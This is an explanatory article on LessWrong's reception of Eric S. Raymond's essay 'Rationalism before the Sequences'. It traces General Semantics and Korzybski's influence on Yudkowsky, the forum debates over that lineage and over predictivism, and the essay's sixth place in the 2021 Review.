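# How LessWrong Received Eric S. Raymond's "Rationalism before the Sequences"

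## General Semantics on LessWrong before 2021

Eric S. Raymond is an American programmer and writer, best known for his part in the open-source movement, whose members publish their software's code for anyone to read and change. He was a founder of the Open Source Initiative and its president until February 2005, according to Cato Unbound's *Eric S. Raymond*, and he maintains the Jargon File, a dictionary of hackers' slang. In *Who Is This ESR Character, Anyway?*, Raymond says he either founded or "re-invented" open source, and prefers the second verb. In March 2021 he posted an essay on the web forum LessWrong, "Rationalism before the Sequences", arguing that the forum's style of thinking had forerunners, chief among them a system from the 1930s called General Semantics. Members of the forum had already been arguing about that system, on and off, for about ten years.

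LessWrong is a forum for people who want to reason more accurately and achieve their goals more effectively. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on reasoning and artificial intelligence, founded it in March 2009. The EA Forum's entry on LessWrong traces it to Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had been writing since November 2006. Yudkowsky's posts from that blog were the forum's first material. They were arranged by theme in series meant to be read in order, so members call them the Sequences. Beshir, who wrote a guided tour of the Sequences, describes their outlook as roughly a mixture of analytic philosophy and popular cognitive science. The Sequences were later published as a book and are the founding texts of what is now called the rationalist community.

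### What Korzybski taught

Alfred Korzybski (1879–1950) was a Polish-American engineer who had lived through the First World War. He thought that humanity was still in its childhood, because it had modern science but kept primitive habits of speech and reaction. In *Science and Sanity* (1933), he offered a training called General Semantics to close this gap. Its best-known sentence is "the map is not the territory", which means that a description or belief is different from the reality it describes. Korzybski added, in a second half that people quote less often, that a good map is useful because its structure resembles the territory's.

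The map and the territory are only two levels out of many. Richard Kennaway, a LessWrong member who had known general semantics since his teens, gives the forum's clearest short account of these levels in *Consciousness of abstraction* (Kennaway, 2020). Light from an apple reaches the eye, which responds only to a narrow band of wavelengths. The nerve signals carry less than the eye took in, and the brain discards most of what they carry as it picks out edges, shapes and objects. The word "apple" then leaves out whatever makes this apple different from the next one. Inferences follow the word, then feelings about the inferences, then talk about the feelings. Each step leaves something out, and Korzybski called the habit of remembering all this "consciousness of abstracting". People can keep adding steps without limit, whereas he thought a dog could not.

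Korzybski designed a teaching aid for it, the Structural Differential. An open-ended parabola represents the thing itself, and a chain of plates hangs below it on strings. Loose strings represent the properties that the next level omits. Korzybski wanted readers to build one and handle it, which Kennaway admits he has never done.

This is why general semantics distrusts the word "is". "That man is a liar" equates a person with a label several steps up the ladder, and a speaker who forgets the steps will react to the label. Korzybski blamed the habit on what he called Aristotelian thinking, with its law of identity (A is A) and its division of everything into true and false. Some of his followers later adopted E-Prime, a version of English without the verb "to be", but his own remedies were milder. *General semantics*, a short reference entry from library science, illustrates two of them,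 index numbers (car1 is not car2) and dates (Roosevelt1930 is not Roosevelt1940). He also recommended using "etc." often, as a reminder that there is more to say, and deliberately pausing before reacting.

A student who fails an algebra test might think "I am bad at math". A teacher of General Semantics would first have her wait a moment, until the sting has passed. The student would then move down the ladder of abstraction from the verdict to the event, a mark of 40 percent on one test on one Tuesday. Because "am" covers the past and future too, she would add a date: this October, she could not yet factor a quadratic. That leaves open what she will be able to do next March. She would also add "etc." as a reminder that the test left out much else about her. Korzybski thought people understood these ideas easily but still reacted to the verdict, so he wanted drill as well as argument.

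The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *General Semantics* dates the movement from 1938, in Chicago, and puts its peak in the 1940s and 1950s. Science-fiction writers were among its keenest readers. A. E. van Vogt gave the system a superhuman hero in *The World of Null-A* ("null-A" stands for non-Aristotelian), serialized in the magazine *Astounding* in 1945. The magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, pressed the ideas on other authors. Robert Heinlein mentioned them in his stories. Konstantinou came to Korzybski through another admirer, the novelist William S. Burroughs. *Korzybski's SF Legacy* (Konstantinou, 2014) credits Korzybski with a big role in the genre's so-called Golden Age.

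Some of general semantics' associations hurt its reputation. Critics called the movement a pseudoscience, and according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, it probably had some influence on Dianetics, the mental therapy that L. Ron Hubbard developed into Scientology. Fill writes in *The Language Impact* that many linguists no longer regard it as a serious school. In *Garner the Grammarian*, Garner (2026) grants that the formal movement has declined but finds that its core principles survive in other fields.

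### Yudkowsky's debt

Raymond's continuity claim is that modern rationalism carries on the project and ideas of General Semantics. It has two parts that are easy to confuse, first that the ideas resemble each other and second that somebody handed them down. Yudkowsky gave good first-hand testimony about the second part years before Raymond's essay.

In 2011, under a post that tried to place Yudkowsky's work within mainstream philosophy, he wrote that Korzybski had explicitly influenced him on language. He took his theory of truth from the logician Alfred Tarski. He also held that some beliefs are meaningful and true even though no experience could distinguish them from their rivals, such as the belief that a photon still exists after passing beyond the edge of the observable universe. Another member suspected that Korzybski would have disagreed on that point. A third advised anyone curious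 about where Yudkowsky "stole" his ideas to look in *Language in Thought and Action*, S. I. Hayakawa's popular introduction to General Semantics.

Yudkowsky confirmed the tip the next year, in the comments on his October 2012 post about the skill of keeping map and territory apart. The post had credited Korzybski with the proverb that the map is not the territory. Yudkowsky explained that he had got "all my reprocessed Korzybski as a kid" from Hayakawa. He had tried *Science and Sanity* at eleven or thirteen but gave up very quickly, which he did not do with physics textbooks.

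General Semantics therefore reached the Sequences through a popularizer, Hayakawa, and how much that matters depends on what he left out. A reader in the same thread who had worked through Korzybski first found Hayakawa weak by comparison, because he passed on the conclusions without the model of the abstracting nervous system that generates them. Kodish (2015) makes much the same complaint in *Korzybski*, a biography that sides with its subject, saying that Hayakawa had picked up pieces of the system and missed what connected them. Supporters of a founder often say this about a popularizer who outsold him, so the complaint should be treated with some caution. Still, it fits the Sequences, which refer constantly to the map and the territory but hardly mention the many levels of the ladder of abstraction.

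That reader had started the discussion by complaining that Yudkowsky was clearing brush through a wilderness with "a paved road 10 feet away". Kennaway disagreed, at first confidently. He had once belonged to one of the two main General Semantics organisations, and could not say that it had produced anything comparable to the Sequences. If Yudkowsky was reinventing the wheel, Kennaway wrote, he was at least making it round. When asked where exactly Yudkowsky had done better, Kennaway withdrew this as "wildly exaggerated" and answered point by point.

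Kennaway judged Yudkowsky much the clearer of the two, and stronger on science because Korzybski wrote before the computer and before the revival of Bayesian statistics, the method of adjusting degrees of belief as evidence comes in. He gave Korzybski the advantage on abstraction, since Korzybski had dealt with maps of maps of maps to any depth and Yudkowsky had never focused on the subject. LessWrong discussed Korzybski's pause before reacting in newer terms, as the contrast between a fast "System 1" and a slow "System 2" in the mind, though Kennaway could not recall Yudkowsky writing about it. Korzybski's campaign against splitting "body" from "mind", or "emotion" from "intellect", had almost no counterpart. Korzybski was motivated by fear of what totalitarian governments could do with words, while Yudkowsky had begun from the problem of making a powerful AI friendly.

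His opponent accepted most of this and emphasized the one point in Korzybski's favor, his explanation of how careless words set off a reaction in a living nervous system. On this reading, Yudkowsky supplied better exercises for avoiding that reaction, such as banning a disputed word and saying what one means without it. The two bodies of work would then complement each other, which is different from Yudkowsky's work descending from Korzybski's.

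### "Me and Less Wrong"

Raymond entered the argument on 5 December 2014, when philh (2014), in *Eric S. Raymond—Me and Less Wrong*, linked to a short post on Raymond's blog. Raymond had written it to answer people who kept asking how he stood in relation to the rationalists. He called himself a "fellow-traveler and ally" of the culture, with no particular wish to be part of it. One major difference, he said, was that he had learned techniques corresponding to much of the LessWrong method from General Semantics, a very long time ago. This is an early and more modest version of the 2021 essay's claim. Raymond says where he learned his own habits and that they match those of the rationalists, but not that the rationalists got theirs from the same place.

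Part of the *Me and Less Wrong* thread was about Raymond's remark that he was not much concerned about the friendly-AI problem because able people were already working on it. A reader thought this made no sense given how few they were. The longer discussion was about Korzybski. One member, who like Raymond had learned General Semantics first, remembered being disappointed when he arrived at LessWrong. People there cited the map and the territory, but he found very little other influence from Korzybski, even though he admired Korzybski and had every reason to notice it.

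Somebody then asked which Korzybski book to read, and Kennaway recommended the Sequences instead. He had found *Science and Sanity* extremely laborious at fifteen and clear as day ten years later ("albeit a rather long day"), and he doubted that it would work on a modern reader. His list of what the two works had in common and what each lacked is the most careful comparison on the forum before 2021.

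| | Kennaway's list in 2014 |
|---|---|
| In both | The gap between word and thing; map and territory; physical things as inexhaustible, ideas of them as finite; no two things ever identical; what modern science implies about reality |
| Missing from Korzybski | Causality; neuroscience and what it implies for free will and identity |
| Weak in the Sequences | Few references to earlier work; causality treated with too much statistics and too little mechanism; too much faith in Bayesian reasoning as the cure for everything |

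The shared items are substantial but quite general, which left room for the sharpest objection in the thread. The user gjm had long ago been put off Korzybski by Martin Gardner, the science writer whose *Fads and Fallacies in the Name of Science* was an early classic of debunking. Gardner considered General Semantics a borderline case that might have considerable scientific merit, and did not class it with the worst cults. But he found *Science and Sanity* a "repetitious mish-mash" of sound ideas from abler people, mixed with confusion and dubious neurology, and held that Korzybski had contributed nothing significant to any field he wrote about. gjm came away with the impression that nothing in the system was both good and original, and asked whether that was wrong and whether it offered anything that one could not find elsewhere.

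Several people tried to answer. One recalled that the repetition and the invented words were deliberate, the first to build new habits and the second to avoid the associations of old terms. Another objected that the question "is that all wrong?" was an example of the either-or thinking that Korzybski warned against. gjm replied with some patience that a word can be misleading without our having to give it up. The same defender mentioned that Albert Ellis, a founder of cognitive behavioural therapy, acknowledged a debt to Korzybski, which shows influence rather than the insight gjm had asked about.

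Kennaway gave a better reply. He wrote that *Science and Sanity* was a work of synthesis, and that he would distrust such a book if it were full of new discoveries. Nobody complains that *The Selfish Gene* contained little that was new to biologists. The right question about a synthesis is "what is old, but seen anew?" gjm then put that question to him, asking what a longstanding LessWrong member, well read in science and philosophy, would learn from the book. Kennaway conceded that such a reader might learn nothing they needed, because they would recognise much of it from the Sequences, just as he had recognised Korzybski in the Sequences.

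This defence of Korzybski's worth seems hard to fault, but it does little to show that he influenced later writers. If he collected his good ideas from the science and philosophy of his day, a later writer who drew on the same sources would end up with a similar collection without owing him anything. Another member asked how Gardner's verdict would apply to the Sequences, and gjm gave a similar account of them, saying that most of their content was standard philosophy, cognitive science and physics, chosen with good taste and well written. Similarity alone therefore can't establish that Korzybski influenced the Sequences, and the case rests mostly on Yudkowsky's childhood copy of Hayakawa.

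### The failure of the older movement

By the end of the decade, some rationalists were interested in Korzybski for a more practical reason. If General Semantics had been "the previous rationality movement", as Nuño Sempere called it, its fate might be a warning. In *Why do social movements fail* (2019), Sempere wrote that the two movements had similar founders and goals and drew members from similar social strata. Each also had a body of fiction, though he thought the older movement's was better. The Institute of General Semantics had run workshops much as the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) did for the rationalists. In 2003 the Institute was considering merging into a Texan university to survive.

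Sempere suggested eight causes. The Institute competed for money with a rival organisation around the magazine *ETC*. Hayakawa, the main force behind the split, became president of the rival and then left to run a university. After Korzybski died, nobody matched his charisma. Few people mastered the system; one of its leading teachers could think of about thirty. Members who wanted to give more of their time found too little to do, and funds were short. Mastery may not have been worth the months it took, compared with, say, learning to program. Sempere also had a "nagging doubt" that the courses did not work, since a training that gave people great powers would hardly have ended up in such a state. The insights were also not unique, since therapists, meditators and anthropologists kept rediscovering them.

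He labelled the study time-capped, and the limit is noticeable. He does not rank the possible causes of the movement's decline, and if the last one, money, were the only cause, the system itself would not be at fault. The point about rediscovery also matters beyond the decline, because when people keep finding an idea independently, its appearance in two places is poor evidence that one descended from the other.

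Soon afterwards a LessWrong user asserted to CFAR that its branch of rationality was "heavily inspired" by General Semantics and asked whether the earlier failure had shaped its strategy. A staff member agreed that General Semantics was in some sense a precursor of ideas in the Sequences and at CFAR, but said that the effect was "mostly indirect" and that it was misleading to speak of heavy influence. He could name one former colleague who had read a lot about the system and often mentioned it. He was in a position to know what the instructors read, but his answer rules out less than it may appear to, because anything that reached CFAR through the Sequences, or through Heinlein and van Vogt, would also count as indirect.

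Others on the forum were more willing to claim descent from Korzybski. A February 2020 post presented him as a "memetic ancestor" whose goal of a science of human improvement had been neglected until Yudkowsky took it up. A commenter wondered whether Korzybski was instead "more like a slightly crazy elder sibling". Someone else guessed that his ideas had passed through science-fiction writers to the transhumanists of the 1990s, on whose mailing lists Yudkowsky had started out, but nobody in the exchange traced the steps.

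### Two posts in December 2020

Two posts on Korzybski appeared on LessWrong on 21 December 2020, three months before Raymond's essay. The site's *General Semantics* page lists the first with 66 karma (points from members' votes) and the second with 21.

The first was by Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher who had been trying again to understand what excited Korzybski's followers. He concluded that confusing the map with the territory is one example of a broader mistake. Korzybski called it "identification", which means treating two different things as the same. Logicians call a version of it equivocation, and therapists and meditation teachers call it "fusion". People who fuse two things must respond to both in the same way. For example, someone who doesn't distinguish a liberal immigration policy from democratic values has to accept or reject them together. Distinguishing them creates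 a delay between stimulus and response, and room to consider each on its merits. Demski found the same exercise in Buddhism and in Nonviolent Communication, a method for talking through conflicts. Readers objected that drawing distinctions takes effort, and that someone about to be hit by a car is better off staying fused with their sense of danger. Demski mostly agreed, and defended only the ability to draw a distinction when one needs it.

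His comparison gives LessWrong readers a reason to return to Korzybski for something the Sequences had not emphasized. It also makes him less special, because it places him among many traditions that had found the same skill in different ways.

Kennaway followed about sixteen hours later with the explanation of the ladder given above. He thought consciousness of abstracting was fundamental to rationality, that the Sequences had touched on it many times, and that it needed a name and an article of its own. He still did not recommend *Science and Sanity* to ordinary readers, and suggested Hayakawa instead. General semanticists had been asking since 1950 where to go after Korzybski, and Kennaway thought the best answer was the Sequences, which he called "Korzybski done right".

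That is about as strong a statement of continuity as anyone on the forum had made, and it came from the member who knew both bodies of work best. Yet when a commenter tried to draw him into the history of philosophy, he declined, writing that a carpenter who wants to frame a barn has little use for the evolutionary history of trees. He said that Korzybski had been one of many influences on Yudkowsky, by way of Hayakawa, and that the Sequences had to be judged on their own merits.

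## The essay of March 2021 and the comments on it

Raymond first tested for interest in the essay with a short post on LessWrong. He said he was thinking of writing some history of "the public project of less-wrongness" as it stood before Yudkowsky tried to systematize it.

Readers were interested in different histories. Ben Pace, who later helped with the essay, thought of LessWrong as continuing the work of Francis Bacon and the Royal Society of 1660. Another reader remembered a 1991 piece by the philosopher David Stove and could not tell whether it was a lone good essay or part of something larger. A third wanted to know what had become of earlier groups. This reader's guess, which roughly fits General Semantics, was that a strong personality usually wins fans, publishes books, coins an idiom or two and dies, and the fans go on praising the books.

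Raymond replied that he could not offer a sweeping history of movements (*All of Eric Raymond's Comments + Replies*). He thought the last group really comparable to the rationalists was the one around Korzybski. His draft was more personal and depended on the premise that his own experience was typical of many twentieth-century "proto-rationalists", including Yudkowsky.

One commenter replied that the answer depended on what counts as comparable, and proposed criteria that included distance from academia, a private jargon, a charismatic leader with mandatory writings, and confidence that a few "Weird Tricks" could solve almost any problem. The commenter thought the followers of the physicist David Deutsch, who published *The Fabric of Reality* in the 1990s, also met that standard and belonged on the list. The commenter added that LessWrong had borrowed Deutsch's argument for the many-worlds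 interpretation of quantum mechanics, just as it had borrowed map and territory from Korzybski.

Raymond knew of Deutsch but had never heard of a movement around him. Because he had been listening for news of rationality training since about 1975, he took this as good evidence that the movement had had very little impact. He also rejected the unflattering criteria. He said that rationalists explained themselves to outsiders much better than general semanticists had, and that nobody had to read the Sequences to belong, since he had not finished them himself. His answer is reasonable about movements but does not address the remark about borrowing. LessWrong could take an argument from Deutsch's book without descending from any Deutschian movement, and the same could be true of a proverb from Korzybski.

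A later exchange in the thread came close to testing Raymond's idea. A reader mentioned the books that Yudkowsky cites as forerunners. Raymond had never seen a list of them, but said he could infer a good deal from the wording of Yudkowsky's short essay "The Twelve Virtues of Rationality" and did not expect many surprises. Pace then posted links to several of Yudkowsky's lists, including one Yudkowsky wrote at the age of twenty. Raymond said he was laughing because he had found nearly all of the two dozen or so sources he expected. This would have been better evidence if he had written down his guesses first.

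### Four sources and a shared fog

Raymond posted *Rationalism before the Sequences* on 30 March 2021. He tells it as a memoir of a bright child in the 1960s and 1970s who believed people could learn to think better but had no idea how, "groping as if in a dense fog". He is about twenty years older than Yudkowsky and had known him slightly over an email list. In 2005 Yudkowsky sent him a book manuscript to review, which covered some of the topics of the Sequences. When Raymond read "The Twelve Virtues" a few years later, he admired its courage and found it full of allusions to books he knew very well. He traces them to General Semantics, analytic philosophy, science fiction and Zen Buddhism.

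Raymond writes that General Semantics was typically the most powerful nonfiction tool that people like him had. His grandfather gave him an introduction to it, Wendell Johnson's *People in Quandaries*, which contained the first advice on rationality that he could act on. He doesn't urge anyone to go back to Korzybski, whom he calls an absolutely terrible writer, and he says some of Korzybski's ideas have aged badly. Raymond had once thought that he might have to modernise the system himself. Then he read the Sequences and concluded that Yudkowsky had done most of the job and added much that nobody knew in Korzybski's day.

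Analytic philosophy, the dominant tradition in English-speaking universities, approaches many philosophical problems by analyzing language. Raymond thinks its ideas were in general circulation. He singles out the habit of looking for a flaw in the map (our model of the world) before declaring the territory (the world itself) mysterious, and the definition of truth as the power to predict future observations. He says such ideas have been central to every version of rationalism since 1900, including Korzybski's and Yudkowsky's.

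Raymond found his motive in science fiction. In Robert Heinlein's story "Gulf" (1949), a spy stumbles on a secret society whose members call themselves Homo Novis and have trained themselves, partly through an invented language, to think faster and more precisely. They are ordinary human beings, not mutants, and the teenage Raymond wanted to deserve to be one of them. He also learned a way of talking from Zen. He holds that Zen rhetoric and meditation can make people feel the gap between map and territory, while argument only lets them know about it, and that the rhetoric still works in English and without the religion.

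Raymond says he is not explaining "where Eliezer got his ideas", which would be "stupidly reductive". He argues that dozens of people, possibly hundreds, were on parallel paths and found much the same things because there was so little to find. "Parallel" is slightly misleading, because people who reach similar views after reading the same few books have not discovered them independently. On Raymond's account, General Semantics is something like a grandparent of his thinking and Yudkowsky's, a weaker connection than if the Sequences continued Korzybski's project. But he does not keep strictly to his disclaimer about the source of Yudkowsky's ideas. He ends by saying that the four sources make the roots of Yudkowsky's "reformation" much easier to understand, and by comparing Yudkowsky's ambition to Korzybski's, since both wanted to turn what they had learned into a system they could teach.

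Raymond offers little evidence for the dozens or hundreds of others. The only witness he names besides Yudkowsky is Nancy Lebovitz, a former LessWrong moderator, who read a draft and said it was "full of stuff I knew already". He had known her since the 1970s, so they may well have been reading each other's books.

### What the stars on the reading list mean

*Rationalism before the Sequences* closes with a list of 26 works. Raymond put a star beside the 18 that Yudkowsky explicitly reports having read. The overlap looks smaller when the works are sorted under the essay's four headings, with a fifth group for those that fit none.

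| Group | Works | Starred | Authors without a star |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Semantics | 4 | 1 | Korzybski, Stuart Chase, Johnson |
| Analytic philosophy | 3 | 0 | C. S. Peirce, Bertrand Russell, W. V. Quine |
| Science fiction | 6 | 6 | none |
| Zen and its relatives | 5 | 3 | Wumen Huikai, Camden Benares |
| Other (probability, evolution, Orwell, Feynman and so on) | 8 | 8 | none |

Of the seven nonfiction works in the two traditions that Raymond discusses first, only Hayakawa's *Language in Thought and Action* has a star, which marks works Yudkowsky had reported reading. Yudkowsky may still have opened some of the unstarred books, since he had tried *Science and Sanity* as a boy. Raymond asked him about Peirce and Quine and learned that he had not read the core texts.

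The list gives no support to a direct influence of Korzybski on Yudkowsky, but fairly good support to an indirect one, by more than one route. "Gulf" and van Vogt's *The World of Null-A* both have stars and draw on General Semantics, and Yudkowsky reports that van Vogt's book excited him more. A novel can easily convey an ambition and a slogan, but it is much worse at conveying the ladder of abstraction or Korzybski's drills, which may be part of why Kennaway found so little about abstraction in the Sequences. Johnson's book, which won Raymond over, has no star, so judging by the list, the two men met the system through different popularizers.

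The last row fits the essay poorly, because Yudkowsky had read everything in it, including E. T. Jaynes on probability and Judea Pearl on reasoning under uncertainty, yet these books belong to none of the four traditions. Raymond granted in the comments that probability theory had influenced Yudkowsky more, and analytic philosophy had influenced him more. He added that he was only then reading Jaynes, and that he had read Richard Feynman's memoirs too late to be influenced by them. At least two of the starred works therefore did not shape Raymond's thinking, and the list is not a record of what both men read when young. Raymond also drew it up after Pace had shown him Yudkowsky's own lists, so the figure of 18 out of 26 is very weak evidence of how much their reading overlapped.

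### Yudkowsky's endorsement and the dispute over meaning

Yudkowsky commented that he ought to say out loud "that I endorse this history", if not every line of it, and called it on the whole well informed and well applied. He is the best person to judge the essay's claims about his own reading, but his endorsement is not an independent check on them, because Raymond had confirmed those details with him by email beforehand and thanks him at the end of the essay. Yudkowsky also could not vouch for what other people were reading when Raymond received Johnson's book, since he was born some years later.

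Yudkowsky's reservation was about truth as prediction. Verificationism is the theory that a statement's meaning lies in the observations that would confirm it, and strict verificationists call a statement meaningless if no observation could bear on it. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never looked hard into the theory's origins partly because he rejected it. The expansion of the universe carries some galaxies so far away that we can never observe them again. The statement "Those galaxies still exist" predicts nothing that anyone here will ever see, but he held that it is meaningful, as he had said of the photon in 2011.

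Raymond replied that the sentence translates trivially into a prediction that if we had some way to observe things beyond the horizon, we would detect the galaxies' signatures. He then cited Yudkowsky's own statement, in *The Useful Idea of Truth*, that any meaningful belief has a truth-condition. Raymond argued that Peirce, the American founder of pragmatism, had seen exactly this in "How to Make Our Ideas Clear" (1878), because a truth-condition amounts to a set of observables. He said the proper name for this view was "predictivism", and that Yudkowsky held it whether or not he liked the word. He challenged Yudkowsky to produce one meaningful claim that could not be reduced to hypothetical future observations, or, in Yudkowsky's own phrase, "anticipated experiences".

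The phrase comes from *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, where Yudkowsky criticizes alchemists for explaining fire by a substance called phlogiston. They could always fit phlogiston to a fire after seeing it, but it never told them what to expect beforehand. One can discard beliefs that predict nothing without holding that they are meaningless, though it is easy to see why the passage reminded Raymond of Peirce. *The Useful Idea of Truth* describes a truth-condition as "some way reality can be" that makes a belief true or false. In its example, a child believes her marble is in the basket, and the marble's location determines whether she is right. Raymond replaces the state of the world with a bundle of observables, which Yudkowsky refuses to do.

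Committed verificationists on the forum had not considered Yudkowsky one of them. *This Territory Does Not Exist*, a LessWrong post defending the strong theory, partly rebuts him and answers older posts of his, including "No Logical Positivist I".

Yudkowsky replied to Raymond with an example from quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds interpretation, which Yudkowsky accepts, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality, and observers in one branch cannot see the others. Critics have used predictivism to call the other branches meaningless. Yudkowsky thought that predictivism does imply this, and that it implies the same about the lost galaxies. He did not think it helped to say "if we could observe them, we would see them", because such an observation would break the laws of physics, so nobody anticipates it. He held instead that we can work out the processes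 that produce what we observe, and may then speak of other things that the same processes produce, even if those things can never affect us.

Raymond suspected that Yudkowsky had learned his predictivism from people who needed to read some Saul Kripke, the philosopher of language and logic. He said that Peirce required a meaningful statement to have a truth condition, but did not require that anyone be able to test it. His example was Bertrand Russell's imagined teapot, which orbits the sun unseen between Earth and Mars. The teapot is either there or not, and a good enough telescope would settle the question. A reply that appears to be Yudkowsky's then asked why one may imagine a faster-than-light trip to a lost galaxy but not a jump to another quantum world, when both are physically impossible. Raymond answered that physicists have at least a theoretical loophole for faster-than-light travel,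 in a solution to Einstein's equations that Miguel Alcubierre found, and that we know what the stars would look like from a distant place. He said that we have no such loophole for jumping between quantum worlds and don't know what we would see there.

Another reader pointed out that if the loophole matters, whether those galaxies exist seems to depend on whether faster-than-light travel is possible, and that they might exist for someone ignorant of physics but not for someone who knew there was no loophole. I think that is a bad consequence, and Yudkowsky's account avoids it. Raymond's looser rule counts the galaxies as existing, but only by appealing to an observer who would find them because they are there.

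The disagreement affects only a small part of the history. If Yudkowsky is right about his own view, the essay's claim that every version of rationalism since 1900 has defined truth as predictive power is false, and the exception is the version the essay is mostly about. That claim belongs to the part on analytic philosophy, where the reading list had no stars, and Raymond's points about General Semantics and science fiction do not depend on it. Raymond treated the disagreement as a matter of expression. Elsewhere in the thread he said a minor flaw of the Sequences was that Yudkowsky had reached predictivism with more "gear-grinding" than a reader of Peirce would have needed.

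### Other readers

A moderator moved the essay to LessWrong's front page, although the site had usually left fairly similar pieces on personal blogs. The moderator thought it passed the usual three checks, with slight doubt about the last, and Raymond said he would have judged it the same way. A moderator also curated it, or selected it as especially worth reading, because it gave perspective on the community's past. The curator could have said something about science fiction, but would not have known how to divide the history into Raymond's four parts or which details to choose. The curator was expressing gratitude for having learned a lot, not judging whether the history was right.

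Several readers recognised themselves in the essay. One, who had read both Raymond and Yudkowsky and many of the listed books, said the story was what they had expected. Another, who was between them in age and had been a hacker since the mid-1980s, had read a great deal of the same science fiction but little philosophy, and had also read computer scientists such as Donald Knuth and Edsger Dijkstra. A 23-year-old who had found most of the Sequences obvious supposed that his father must have read the same books.

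The reply most useful for assessing Raymond's premise came from someone who had also been a rationalist before Yudkowsky but who shared only one of Raymond's influences, science fiction. He grew up in a family that took the relevance of reason for granted. When his parents asked whether they should have raised him in their own parents' Judaism, he said he preferred the religion they actually believed in, "18th century rationalism", by which he meant Adam Smith and David Hume. Anecdotes from people who chose to comment can't show how common Raymond's path was, but the commenters mentioned science fiction more readily than General Semantics. One reader who found the influence of science fiction and Zen obvious said the part about General Semantics was news.

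Readers were more doubtful about Zen. One had never thought of it as a central theme of the Sequences and was still not convinced. Raymond replied that he would not call it a central theme either, only "a recurring rhetorical device". He said Yudkowsky imitates Zen's way of talking to shift the reader's mental stance, without adopting the Buddhist content. Adam Zerner thanked him for clarifying. Raymond's example was a line from "The Twelve Virtues", which warns that people who speak too much of the Way will not attain it. Another reader asked for quotations from the Sequences themselves, and Raymond thought a proper collection would need its own post. His replies make Zen look more like a feature of Yudkowsky's style than a source of his ideas.

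Another reader thought that the essay had left out a whole line of influence. Yudkowsky had said that two books made him a transhumanist, a believer in using technology to go beyond human limits: K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, on building machines atom by atom, and Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*. The reader said that the Sequences "borrow a ton from Drexler". Raymond answered that both books had been on his list until he cut it down to works on training people to be rational, because he thought a reader in 1975 could not act on the idea of uploading one's mind to a computer. But a list limited to works on rationality training will naturally make a movement that trained people in rationality look like the main ancestor. The same reader recommended Kodish's biography of Korzybski, which Raymond had not known existed despite his years with General Semantics.

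Commenters briefly discussed Raymond's politics after someone wondered why he provoked such strong opinions. A commenter answered with paraphrases from his blog, and the moderator habryka objected that one paraphrase had changed "white rioters" to "white people". The commenter apologised, corrected it, and said that none of this should affect how people read the essay.

In Raymond's summary of "Gulf", the new humans, Homo Novis, must think clearly even when they are hungry, exhausted or in combat. A reader replied that, as a LessWronger, he did not see himself that way. He wanted to be able to recognize which surroundings would make him irrational and stay out of them. His example was social media, which wrecked his attention and made him self-conscious. Another commenter compared this to martial arts, where a fighter should be able to fight on bad ground but need not seek it out. A third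 linked an earlier post in which he had argued that people's accuracy depends less on resisting bad incentives than on finding places with good ones.

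## The vote, the reviews and the prize

The comments under the essay show what readers thought of it when it was new. LessWrong asked its members again almost two years later, in the 2021 Review, a vote on the best posts written in 2021. The site holds this review every year, once the posts are more than a year old. By then the hype has died down, and members can ask whether a post's claims still seem valid and whether it has been of lasting use.

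### How the 2021 Review worked

The review began in December 2022 and had three phases. Members first nominated posts by giving them a preliminary score. A post with at least two positive scores went on to the second phase, in which anyone could write a comment reviewing it in hindsight. A post needed at least one review to reach the final ballot, which showed voters the reviews. Only people who had registered before January 2021 could vote.

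Members published 4,506 posts in 2021, according to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*. Of these, only 452 were nominated and 149 received at least one review, according to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, published on 1 February 2023, which also counts 238 voters. RobertM (2023), in *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, gives 291 nominations for the same year, probably because that count excludes posts with a single positive vote.

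A voter could give a post a score of 1 (good), 4 (quite important) or 9 (extremely important), or a negative score of the same size. Each voter had 500 points to spend, and going over that limit shrank all their scores in proportion. A 1 used one point, a 4 used ten and a 9 used forty-five, so 500 points were enough for eleven 9s, which add up to 99, or fifty 4s, which add up to 200. This system encouraged people to spread their approval widely and made a 9 a sign of real enthusiasm.

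### Sixth place

Raymond's essay came sixth, though the published results list it as number 5 because they count from 0. Mark Xu's "Strong Evidence is Common" won. Holden Karnofsky's "This Can't Go On", which argues that the world economy cannot keep growing at its present rate for very long, came fifth. Duncan Sabien's "Lies, Damn Lies, and Fabricated Options", about choices that look available but are not, came seventh. Four of the top ten posts were about artificial intelligence, and only Raymond's was about the community's history. Owain Evans's post on earlier people who called themselves rationalists came 28th.

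The essay placed sixth more through broad approval than enthusiasm. Three voters gave it a 9 and about fifteen gave it a 4, while the technical report on AI two places higher received eight 9s. One voter gave the essay −9, a score that only one other post in the top ten received. These results reflect the opinions of a few dozen people, because most voters skipped most posts. Even the winning post received fewer than fifty scores.

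A post's rank also depends on the posts it competes with. Some members who looked through the posts of 2021 found fewer exciting ones than they remembered from earlier years. In *The 2021 Review Phase*, the organiser admitted to feeling somewhat the same way, but wasn't sure the impression was right.

The organisers had asked members to vote on how important each post's intellectual contribution was. A score of 4 for the essay could have come from a voter who had checked the history or from one who merely liked the reading list. The essay's negative scores are even harder to interpret, because negative votes were labelled "misleading, harmful or unimportant". The −9 may have come from someone who thought Raymond had the history wrong or someone who thought it did not matter. One member complained during the vote that the positive and negative labels did not match.

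Raemon, the moderator who awarded the prizes, announced them on 10 February in *Prizes for the 2021 Review*. He ranked the posts mainly by a weighted score that triple-counted voters with 1,000 or more karma, which members earn through popular posts and comments. Two posts stood out at the top and won $800 each. Raymond's was in the next group, eight posts that Raemon picked out by eye, which won $600 each. Another seventeen won $400 each. Raemon wrote that the prizes would have been significantly larger before the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to causes close to the community.

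### The collection and the karma

The results post had promised "Best of 2021" books or online sequences, but LessWrong lists printed books only for 2018, 2019 and 2020. The last of them, *The Carving of Reality*, has 43 essays by 29 authors, according to *Book Launch*.

The winners of 2021 went instead into a new online collection of the top fifty posts from every annual review, which kave (2024) announced in *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages*. kave explained that the printed books had reached only a small fraction of the essays' readers and had required constant work from the team. The collection is divided into six thematic "books", including Rationality and AI Strategy. Readers can also group the posts by year, in order of rank, and Raymond's essay is sixth for 2021. Gold buttons above each essay's title link to its reviews.

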